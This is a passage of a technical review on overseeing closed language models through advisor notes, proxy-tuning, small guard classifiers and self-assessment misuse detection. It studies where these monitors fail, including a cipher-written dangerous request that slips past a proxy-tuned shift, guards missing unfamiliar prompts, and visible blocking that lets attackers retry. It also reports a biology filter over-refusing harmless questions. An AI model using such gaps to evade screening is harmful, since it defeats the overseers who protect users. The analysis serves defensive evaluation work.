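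Claude can solve a task without following the strategy it was given. In one of their exercises, Claude has to write a function that checks whether every book on a wish list is on a shelf. If the strategy recommends Python's sets and Claude instead writes a simple loop that passes the tests, the strategy still counts as executable. The prompt explicitly allows Claude to use its own approach. Executability is a good target for training, but it doesn't measure whether the closed model followed the strategy.

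### What a reader of the note learns

Asawa and colleagues describe their method as interpretable, and some of their examples support this. For a bug in Tenacity's statistics, the untrained advisor wrote a long plan that guessed at the fix. After training, its advice was to inspect the statistics property, and it included a command to search the code for that word. A programmer can see why this advice saves the agent steps.

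The advisor's notes for the review task included more than the length each user wanted. One user, Matei, wanted ten-word reviews. After training, the advisor's note for *Frankenstein* specified about 8–10 words and included a finished eleven-word review as an example. GPT-4o mini could have done well by copying the example, in which case the advisor wrote the review. Another user, Alex, wanted 1,000 words. The note specified that length but attributed it to Alex's preference for detailed analysis, which was not part of the experiment. Training didn't correct this invented reason because the reward checked only the length.

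ExecTune's note on the bookshelf exercise contains a similar mistake. It mentions what the "gold solution" uses, although the guide is given only the problem. The mistake probably comes from the training data, since the strong model that wrote the example strategies was given the solutions.

Notes also adapt to the closed model used in training. Asawa and colleagues offer this as the reason GPT-5 matched preferences less exactly than GPT-4o mini did. Suppose a closed model consistently writes reviews 20% too short. If the user wants 1,000 words, the note that gets the highest reward would ask for 1,250. The note would be easy to read, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about the user because the note is an instruction tailored to one particular model.

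Asawa and colleagues take transfer between models as further evidence of interpretability. Transfer is evidence against the advisor and closed model having developed a private code, but it doesn't show that the reasons in a note are true or that the second model used them.

A narrower format makes notes easier to audit. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) had an 8-billion-weight advisor fill in a form for a financial research agent built by the company Samaya. The advisor chooses from 103 prewritten directives, such as covering every company named in the question, and also sets options such as the answer's length and which sources to use. People can read all the directives before deployment, and the advisor can't give false reasons in free text. With this advice, the agent met 56.6% of the grading criteria on a public benchmark, up from 52.9%. Koyluoglu acknowledges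 that the agent doesn't follow every suggestion.

### Removing and swapping the advice

Advice can be correct and still have no effect. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. More detailed advice about searching wouldn't help this agent, even if it were correct, but advice to look up the number would prevent a failure. An operator would need to run the closed model with different advice to learn which advice helps, because reading it isn't enough.

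For each test case, the operator would run the closed model several times under each of these conditions:

- **No note.** In the three-step design, the closed model should still get its draft back with a request to revise it. Otherwise the benefit of a second attempt looks like a benefit of advice.
- **The advisor's note for this case.**
- **A note for another case.** It should come from the same task and be about as long.
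- **An altered note.** One instruction changes and the rest stays the same.

Suppose the operator tests the closed model on 200 tax returns. It gets 130 right with no notes, 154 with the note written for each return, and 128 when the notes are swapped between returns. The improvement then comes from advice specific to each return. If the model had got 150 right with swapped notes, 20 of the 24 extra correct answers would come from general reminders, and one fixed prompt would probably work as well.

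The operator should also count repaired and broken answers separately, because a net gain of 24 could mean 24 repaired and none broken, or 44 repaired and 20 broken. Lingam and colleagues build this check into training through H, the penalty for doing worse with a strategy than without one.

Altering the note lets the operator test whether the closed model follows a specific instruction. If the original note has an instruction to include self-employment tax and the altered one has an instruction to leave it out, the operator can check whether the tax disappears from the answer. This is even easier with agents because their actions are visible. The operator could change the search term in the Tenacity note and look at the agent's next command. Unlike executability, this test measures whether the model follows the advice separately from whether it succeeds at the task.

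Koyluoglu has already run parts of this test, removing one field at a time from ideal advice written by a model that had seen the grading. The full advice raised coverage of the essential criteria from 63.0% to 69.3%, but removing the directives lowered it to 62.6%. Removing any other field had a smaller effect. Most of the benefit clearly came from the directives, though the test had 100 questions and one run per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise.

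Agrawal and colleagues also use swapped notes, but to help choose which corrections to train on. They take a response the closed model has already given and have the advisor calculate its probability with the real note, without it, and with a note from another task. Choosing corrections this way worked better than choosing at random by 2.5 to 4.9 points. The closed model never receives the swapped note, so the calculation shows how much the note changes the advisor's prediction of the closed model, which is only indirect evidence about the closed model itself.

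Even the full test doesn't show how the closed model used a note. Two models might both add the missing tax, one because it worked through the advisor's argument and the other because the note made it recheck the form. Both would pass the test, but they might behave differently when a note is wrong in a way the operator hasn't tested.

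## Adjusting word probabilities: proxy-tuning

In proxy-tuning, a small model directly changes the closed model's next-token probabilities, by an amount that the operator can calculate exactly. An advisor's note, by contrast, has an effect only if the closed model uses it, and outsiders can't see how that happens. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced proxy-tuning as a way to get the effect of fine-tuning a large model without changing its weights.

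### The rule

The method needs two versions of a small open model: one that somebody has fine-tuned for the desired behaviour, and the same model before that fine-tuning. All three models read the text so far. For every token that could come next, the code then computes

new score = large model's score + (tuned small model's score − untuned small model's score)

The part in brackets is the shift. The code turns the new scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Log-probabilities work as well as raw scores because the two differ by a constant, which cancels out.

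Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model has only three candidates for the next token. The third, "What", would begin another quiz question, a natural continuation for a model that has only learned to continue text. The scores are invented.

| | Canberra | Sydney | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Small model, tuned | 1.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Small model, untuned | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
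| Shift | +1.0 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| New score | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Probability, large model alone | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |
| Probability, tuned small model alone | 36.6% | 60.4% | 3.0% |
| Probability, combined | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |

On its own, the large model would probably output another question, and the tuned small model would probably output Sydney. The combination will most likely output Canberra. Fine-tuning trained the small model to answer instead of continuing the quiz, and applying the shift to the large model makes it answer too. Both cities get the same shift, so Canberra stays more likely than Sydney, as it was in the large model.

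### Matching vocabularies

The subtraction only works if all three models use the same tokens. If the large model has a single token for "Canberra" and the small one splits the word in two, the small model has no single score to add. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by mostly using models from Meta's Llama 2 family, which share a vocabulary. They also note that developers often publish a closed model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

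Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, removed the restriction for most open models. Given the letters "hypot", for example, their software finds every valid sequence of tokens that could cover them, groups the sequences by the next byte, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Models with different tokens then make predictions about the same 256 bytes, so proxy-tuning can combine them. A Llama 3.1 model proxy-tuned this way did better than both the untuned Llama and the small tuned model. But generating text byte by byte is slower, and the sums need probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which closed models don't return.

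### Emulated fine-tuning

A few months earlier, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had used the same arithmetic in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* to study which of a model's abilities come from pre-training and which come from fine-tuning. Developers pre-train a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it to be a useful assistant.

They treat fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the pre-trained model. Under that description, one can recover a reward for any answer y to a prompt x from the two models alone:

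r(x, y) = log P_tuned(y | x) − log P_untuned(y | x)

They call this difference the behaviour delta. Adding the delta from a small pair of models to a large pre-trained model approximates fine-tuning the large model. Adding the delta from a large pair to a small pre-trained model likewise approximates large-scale fine-tuning on top of small-scale pre-training.

Mitchell and colleagues combined pre-training at one model size with fine-tuning at another, using the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. Adding a small model's fine-tuning delta to a large pre-trained model gave nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large one. Adding a large model's delta to a small pre-trained model mostly made answers more helpful. GPT-4 graded the answers. Its judgments on whether an answer contained a factual error matched those of human annotators only 61% of the time,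 although the researchers judged GPT-4 correct in 77% of the disagreements they rechecked.

If the shift a large model learns makes answers more helpful than the shift a small model learns, the two are not interchangeable, which matters to anyone using a small model's shift in place of a large one's.

### What it did for Llama 2

Liu and colleagues steered the untuned Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights, taking the shift from the 7-billion-weight (7B) chat model and its untuned version. These are the results for the 70B model:

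| Benchmark | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended instructions), % of wins against an older model | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM (school maths), % correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, % toxic (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice, % correct | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers, % true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

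The paper's main measure is the share of the gap closed, which is the improvement from proxy-tuning divided by the improvement from tuning the large model directly. Averaged over the five rows, it was 88.1% for the 70B model and 91.1% for the 13B model.

Those averages make the method look better than it is. On GSM, proxy-tuning closed only 53% of the 70B model's gap, while on open-ended TruthfulQA it closed 121%, which raised the average. The untuned model is also a very low starting point because it barely answers questions. By the same formula, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap. An operator who already has that small model gains 9 points on GSM and 5.5 on AlpacaFarm by adding a model ten times its size, which is a real but much smaller improvement than the 88% figure suggests.

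For programming, Liu and colleagues took the shift from Code Llama 7B, a version of Llama 2 with further training on code. In three of four comparisons, the larger proxy-tuned model solved fewer problems than Code Llama 7B alone. They suggest that more general pre-training doesn't help once a model has specialised. But on one benchmark the directly tuned 70B model scored 89.2%, against 68.9% for the 7B model, so size can help a code model. The proxy-tuned 70B model gained little of that benefit, scoring 70.7%.

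Training the small model on a single task gave better results. On trivia questions, the proxy-tuned 70B model reached 62.7%, almost the same as direct fine-tuning (63.1%). On GSM, it reached 53.9%, compared with 67.9% for direct fine-tuning.

### GPT-3.5 and its top five tokens

Liu and colleagues also tried using the method to update a closed model's knowledge of the news. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 whose training data reportedly ended in September 2021. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers used multiple-choice questions and adjusted only the scores of the tokens A, B, C and D.

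*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* retrieved ten articles for each of 3,531 news questions and trained Llama 2 7B on them. This raised the small model's own accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Applying the resulting shift in its word probabilities to GPT-3.5 raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%, or roughly 80 more correct answers. The gain is small but unlikely to be chance, and it came from a much weaker model. The result probably overstates the benefit, because the training articles were found by searching for the test questions. The paper acknowledges this and calls the small model an "oracle" expert.

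They couldn't have gone beyond one-letter answers, because the interface always started a new reply instead of continuing a partly written one. Their code had no way to choose a token and then get GPT-3.5's predictions for the next one.

### Since 2025

Researchers still use and extend the arithmetic, mostly on open models. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) applies it to long chains of reasoning. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) includes proxy-tuning as a baseline and reports that its average accuracy ranges from about 82% to 87%, depending on the pair of models. The "black-box" models in that comparison, such as Qwen3-14B, were all open models treated as closed. The 11 tasks only require choosing among a few labels or options, so they provide little evidence about long answers.

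*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses no small model. Its method learns one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary by querying the large model, then applies the same adjustments at every step. This improved untuned models on maths and reasoning benchmarks. The method needs an interface that accepts adjustments, but the interface needn't return probabilities. OpenAI's request format has a field for such adjustments, but Anthropic's compatibility layer ignores that field.

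Outsiders can't use proxy-tuning on GPT-6 Astra, Claude or Gemini 3.x because of the limits on log-probabilities described earlier. Those limits also rule it out on GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI describes as close to Astra in performance, because that model always reasons. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) tested closed models for a related measurement and got usable log-probabilities only from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The test read only the first token, which would be enough to repeat the multiple-choice experiment but not to steer a paragraph.

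Restoring log-probabilities for the visible answer wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a reasoning model may settle its answer in hidden reasoning, and an outsider would have to shift those tokens too. The developer has also already fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, so a useful shift would have to add something new, such as recent news or a company's house style.

### What a known shift can predict

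Where an operator does have access, proxy-tuning allows an unusually precise statement about the small model's influence. For any two tokens a and b,

log odds of a over b, combined = log odds of a over b, large model alone + (shift of a − shift of b)

In the Australian example, the shift multiplies the odds of "Canberra" over "What" by e⁴, or about 55, whatever the large model's scores are. There is no such formula for how an advisor's note changes the odds.

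The resulting probability still depends on the large model. Suppose a shift lowers a harmful token's score by 3 points relative to all other tokens, which divides its odds by about 20. If the large model gave that token a 50% chance, the combined system gives it about 5%, but if the large model gave it 99.9%, it still has a 98% chance. The operator sees the large model's scores only for texts the code has already sent, so they can't rely on the shift alone to keep the harmful token unlikely on a new prompt.

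Long answers are harder to predict, because each chosen token changes the text that all three models read next. Liu and colleagues found that the combined system and the untuned large model preferred different tokens at 13.5% of positions on GSM and 24.6% on ToxiGen, mostly near the start of an answer. Steering only the first few tokens didn't work well, because the large model tended to fall back into endless repetition.

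One GSM problem asks how much Janet earns from selling her ducks' eggs. The untuned 13B model gave only an answer, $16, while the proxy-tuned version first accounted for the eggs she eats and bakes with and got the correct answer, $18. Across the benchmark, the shift raised the probability of tokens to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, more than twice as much as it did for tokens to the right, where the result goes. Studying the shift alone might therefore have been enough to predict that the system would show its working, but whether the arithmetic was correct depended more on the large model.

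Mitchell and colleagues identify two further complications. First, their theory assigns the reward to a whole answer, but sampling whole answers correctly would require summing over every possible answer, so they apply the correction one token at a time. The system can therefore choose a promising opening that leads to a bad answer. Second, if the large model gives a rare token a probability of 0.1% and the untuned small model gives it 0.001%, the rule multiplies the tuned small model's probability for that token by 100, even though both estimates may be little better than noise. Turning this multiplication off for the least likely tokens reduced factual errors slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but a stricter cut-off raised them to 0.352.

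On TruthfulQA, the shift combined the effects of fine-tuning and prompting. Liu and colleagues gave the chat model a prompt telling it to be honest and safe but gave the two untuned models no such prompt, so the subtraction can't separate the two effects.

These benchmarks also don't test what happens when the small models can't understand a request. If a user writes a dangerous request in a cipher that only the large model can read, the tuned and untuned small models may give nearly the same scores. The shift would then be close to zero, and the large model would answer almost as if it were unsteered. An operator could log every shift and check the answers where it was unusually small, but it would also be small on harmless text that needed no steering.

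The operator can run controlled experiments on steering strength, because the code can multiply the shift by any number. Liu and colleagues varied this multiplier from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. Answers became steadily more truthful as the multiplier rose, but they were most informative at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline more questions. The operator knows exactly how much steering each setting applies, but has to generate and grade answers to learn how it affects them.

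## Screening prompts and answers: small guard classifiers

A guard classifier needs only text, so it works with any closed model, and the operator decides what happens when it flags something.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Many open guards follow the design of Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to read a prompt with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with a description of each, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's, the conversation itself, and the format of the reply. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if "unsafe", lists the violated categories on the second.

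In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under category 3, criminal planning.

"Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the operator can use the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a score and compare it with a threshold.

Meta's red team, which usually looks for ways to make models misbehave, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. A quarter of these went into the test set. Only 89 prompts and 96 responses concerned self-harm, so the scores for that category are based on about two dozen test prompts and two dozen test responses.

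Inan and colleagues also trained the model to classify using only the categories in its prompt. For some training examples, they deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the correct reply to "safe". If criminal planning is not on the list, the model should label the tiger answer "safe". This lets operators choose their own categories, but a "safe" label means only that the model found none of the listed harms.

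The scores here are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really bad, and recall is another name for the true-positive rate. On prompts from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, at 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847. Each classifier did better on the policy its own developer had written. Adding a few examples of each category to the prompt raised Llama Guard's score on OpenAI's set to 0.872.

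### Three current open guards

Newer guards differ mainly in how the operator specifies what they should detect. The details below come from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and *Shieldstral* (2026), by Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues at the French company Mistral AI.

| | gpt-oss-safeguard | Qwen3Guard | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|---|
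| Developer | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral AI |
| Weights | 20 or 120 billion | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | 3 billion |
| Training examples | not published | 1.19 million | 54.1 million |
| What the operator sets | A written policy | Strict or loose mode | A yes-or-no question, with a policy if wanted |
| Reply | Reasoning, then a verdict | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with a category | A score from 0 to 1 |

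**gpt-oss-safeguard** takes a written policy as input each time it classifies a text. A traditional classifier instead learns its rules from thousands of labelled examples, so the developer has to retrain it whenever the rules change. A gaming forum using gpt-oss-safeguard could write a paragraph about posts that discuss cheating, test it the same day and reword it the next. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a page of Mozilla documentation, describes a setup in which the policy goes into the system message and the reply ends with VIOLATION or SAFE.

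OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6% when tested on several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the label was right for every policy, so these scores understate how often the models apply a single policy correctly. With five policies, for example, a model that got each label right 85% of the time would get all five right only 44% of the time, assuming independent errors. OpenAI doesn't give the actual number of policies.

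The closed model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2% on the same test. OpenAI says both guards outperformed it, but the 20-billion-weight guard led by 0.4 points and OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases, so it is safer to call this a tie. Matching a much larger model is still a good result, and gpt-oss-20b scored 32.1% before it was trained as a guard.

OpenAI also notes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning about every text is slow. It warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. An operator can test whether a clause mattered by deleting it and checking whether the verdict changes.

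**Shieldstral** answers one question about a text or image, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?" The software takes the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" and computes

score = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

If the raw scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the result is 0.82. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so log-probabilities for a yes-or-no question can give the same exact reading of a model's internal state. The operator can always get this reading here because the weights are open. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the model runs on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory.

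Checking text against a long policy takes several questions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied the social network Bluesky's policy by running Shieldstral ten times per post, once for each harm label. A post counted as safe if all ten scores were below 0.5, and otherwise it got the label with the highest score. Each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm. If each one wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts, independently of the others, the ten together would wrongly flag almost 10%.

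Most of Shieldstral's training examples are publicly available safety data that Calvi and colleagues rewrote as questions. They also used a language model to produce 4.4 million examples for training Shieldstral to distinguish between similar categories. The language model rewrote harmless texts so that each violated one category but not a neighbouring one, then wrote a question about each category. For instance, a text about a kidnapping can be harmful, but the correct answer can still be "no" when the question is about physical violence.

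On a validation set with unfamiliar categories, the model trained on public data alone found 46% of violations, with a precision of 90.8%. Adding the generated examples raised recall to 95% but lowered precision to 75.9%, because the model flagged too much. Blending the weights of three differently trained versions gave a recall of 85.7% and a precision of 92%.

**Qwen3Guard** has nine fixed categories, including copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics", which the Qwen Team defines as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. The operator can, however, change how the system treats borderline cases. Strict mode counts "controversial" texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe.

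To find controversial examples, the Qwen Team split the training data in half. On each half they trained some models that leaned towards "safe" and others that leaned towards "unsafe", then used them to label the other half. They labelled a text "controversial" when the two kinds of model disagreed. Most of the original labels came from votes by several versions of Qwen, which agreed well with a set of human labels. A second version of Qwen3Guard scores an answer token by token, so an operator can stop a bad answer before it is finished.

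### Who ran the tests

Most published results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard with 92% precision and 85.7% recall has an F1 of 88.7%. This table covers two public test sets of prompts. Its scores, like all those given so far for the three guards, come from the guards' own developers.

| F1, % | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat | Tested by |
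|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 82.9 | 79.3 | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 82.9 | 79.9 | OpenAI |
| gpt-5-thinking (closed) | 79.8 | 81.0 | OpenAI |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict | 68.8 | 68.9 | Qwen Team |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, loose | 81.3 | 82.8 | Qwen Team |

OpenAI wrote its own policy prompts for these tests, so small differences between its rows and the Qwen Team's mean little. Qwen3Guard's two modes differ by 12 to 14 points, far more than the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard do. On tests like these, matching the guard's strictness to the test's definition of harm affects scores more than making the guard bigger.

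The choice of strict or loose mode also affects how guards compare. The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0% for its 8-billion-weight guard on seven English prompt benchmarks, using whichever mode scored higher on each one. PolyGuard, an older open guard, averages 87.0%. When the Qwen guard uses the same mode throughout, its average is slightly lower than PolyGuard's, at 86.2% in strict mode and 86.3% in loose mode. An operator with labelled examples could choose the better mode for one product, but couldn't switch modes from prompt to prompt.

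Calvi and colleagues instead averaged Qwen3Guard's two modes when they compared it with Shieldstral. On their text benchmarks, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b tied at 84.9%. On their test of new policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's lead is impressive because they built the test with the same method as part of Shieldstral's training data, although they used different categories and different models to write it. On images, which gpt-oss-safeguard can't read, Shieldstral scored 83.8% and the next-best model 77.6%.

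### A million conversations

None of these scores measures how well a guard will perform on ordinary traffic, where harmful conversations are rare. For example, a guard with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% might screen a million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

- There are 100 harmful conversations. The guard flags 90 and misses 10.
- There are 999,900 harmless ones. The guard flags 9,999.

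About 1 flag in 112 is real. In general, if p is the share of conversations that are harmful,

share of flags that are real = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. For half of the flags to be real here, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm in 11,000 harmless conversations.

Benchmark scores don't reveal this problem because benchmarks are full of harmful examples. Before its safety training, Shieldstral's base model called every text in the validation set safe and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the examples were violations. With that mix, the final model's precision of 92% implies a false-positive rate of roughly 12%, which would produce 120,000 false alarms on the million conversations. The real number would surely be much lower, since many of the non-violations in the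 set are harmful texts from a neighbouring category and ordinary conversations are easier to classify. But the operator can't work out how much lower from the model's F1 of 88.7%.

Most public test sets are also too small to confirm a very low false-positive rate. If a guard flags none of n harmless examples, its true false-positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless examples with no false alarms. The English benchmarks that Calvi and colleagues used contain between 100 and 3,021 examples, including harmful ones.

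One remedy is to check flagged conversations a second time. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers on everything and passes what they select to Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based gpt-oss-safeguard. If a second check with the same 90% and 1% rates looked at the 10,089 flagged conversations, it would keep 81 of the harmful ones and about 100 of the harmless ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct, and the second model would have read only 1% of the traffic. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but in practice a harmless conversation wrongly flagged by the first is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by the second. The second check can also require a lot of computation at scale. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches.

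How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does next. Ten thousand false alarms are a minor problem if each one only triggers another automatic check, but they would annoy a lot of customers if each one led to a refusal.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Developers choose which benchmarks to report and may have trained their guards on similar or identical prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards, none developed by Young, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% (plus or minus about 8 points) on the new ones.

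The scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable because the public set has a much larger share of harmless prompts. A guard that let everything through would have scored 46% on the public set, where 600 prompts were harmless, and 7% on the new set, where only 10 were. Correcting for this shrinks the gap but doesn't remove it. To reach 91.0% on the public prompts, Qwen3Guard must have flagged at least 83% of the harmful ones, even if it passed every harmless one. On the new prompts, it can't have flagged more than 36% of the harmful ones, so the gap is at least 47 percentage points.

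Young suggests that the public prompts may have leaked into the guards' training data. Alternatively, the new prompts may be harder, or Young's idea of what a guard should refuse may differ from the Qwen Team's policy. Any of the three would be a problem for an operator relying on the published scores.

IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had a gap of only 6.5 points. Young argues that guards should be judged mainly on how well they generalise. But a small gap is reassuring only if both scores are high, since a guard with two equally low scores would have no gap.

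Guard classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar formats. Qwen3Guard was trained on prompts and responses, and *BraveGuard* (2026) reports that it had an accuracy of 48.2% and a recall of 15.8% on records of AI agents' actions. That test comes from the developers of a competing guard, and other small models exist for screening such records.

### What an operator can do with the weights

An operator can run an open-weight guard on its own traffic as often as it likes, without asking the developer. It can try different thresholds and look for patterns in the guard's mistakes. If prompting isn't enough, it can train the guard further. Inan and colleagues found that Llama Guard needed only 20% of the ToxicChat training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 7B trained on all of it.

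The operator can easily count false alarms by running the guard on real conversations and having people read only the flagged ones. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, dividing this count by the total number of conversations gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate.

Misses are much harder to count. In the example above, the 10 missed conversations are among about 990,000 that the guard passed, so a reviewer would have to read about 99,000 on average to find one. Operators therefore have to test the guard on harmful examples they have written or collected, and the accuracy of the resulting true-positive rate depends on the quality of those examples.

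An operator can also keep one version of the guard for as long as it wants. Customers have no such control over the filters in front of a closed model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. Flagged prompts went to a weaker model or were refused, and as a result several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, from Understanding AI, reports that the question "What is protein?" was sent to the weaker model. Within days the same question received a normal answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad biology filter so that it could release the model sooner, then spent several weeks rewriting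 the filter's rules to allow harmless uses. That may have been a sensible choice, but customers couldn't measure the filter's scores or move its threshold, as they could have with an open guard.

Harm that the policy doesn't mention remains hard to detect, however closely the operator studies the guard. For example, a policy that covers only dangerous or abusive content doesn't cover an answer that misstates a tax refund.

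A guard can also miss harm that only a more knowledgeable reader would notice. Suppose a closed model gives a dose for an uncommon drug that is ten times too high. The policy forbids dangerous medical advice, but a 3-billion-weight guard may not have learned the right dose. If it hasn't, it can't distinguish the answer from any other polite reply about medicine. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard can misjudge matters beyond its training data. The operator could confirm that the guard gave the answer a low score, and even find out which words influenced the score, without learning that the dose was wrong.

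### When the closed model assesses itself

That weakness is the main argument for screening with a larger model instead. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, a forum post, argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so more powerful models should be able to catch subtler problems. The most capable model available for screening is often the closed model that produced the answer.

*PGuard* (2026) calls a guardrail external if it is a separate safety model, and native if it gets its signals from the protected model itself. Only the developer of a closed model can build native guardrails that depend on the model's activations. In October 2026 Anthropic described a native method that needs only text, in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess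 the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence explanation.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which is probably also a Claude model, since Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* says the company's classifiers are prompted or fine-tuned Claude models. Self-assessment isn't penalized for missing harm that the stronger classifier also missed, and some of its false positives may be real misuse that the stronger classifier overlooked. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026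 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't found.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that Anthropic's method adds less than 2% to the computation because it can reuse results stored when Claude processed the conversation. A separate safety model has to read everything again, which in some systems takes almost a quarter of the computing power.

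To train Fable 5 for the task, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, write example assessments based on the full safety rules. Anthropic first trained Fable 5 to imitate these, then rewarded it for getting the format, categories and priority right. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, detection of those harms hardly fell. This suggests that the model relies on prior knowledge about harm and doesn't just match examples.

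At a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest of four models detected about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. (The 96% is higher than Fable 5's 78%, so it presumably comes from a different test.) The small models were using a method Anthropic had built for Claude, so a guard trained on millions of labelled examples might do much better. In OpenAI's multi-policy test, by contrast, a 20-billion-weight guard matched gpt-5-thinking. A plausible explanation for both results is that small models do well when the policy is explicit and the harm is plain in the text, but fall behind when the judgment requires knowledge or keeping track of a long context.

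Self-assessment still has the base-rate problem. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations. To deal with this, Anthropic's system groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team, according to 凤凰网. This works well if false alarms are random, because a harmless account with 100 conversations in a day would then get one false flag on average, and the chance of ten or more that day would be less than one in ten million. False alarms won't be completely random, since a biology teacher who triggers one will probably trigger another. Grouping still helps a great deal with large-scale misuse. It led Anthropic to a single API customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which the company reported to the US National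 Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

Anthropic doesn't use self-assessment to block answers as the model produces them. In a test, attackers still succeeded 54% of the time with this kind of blocking, compared with 79% without it. Unlike silent flagging, blocking lets people know at once that they have been flagged, so they can try again.

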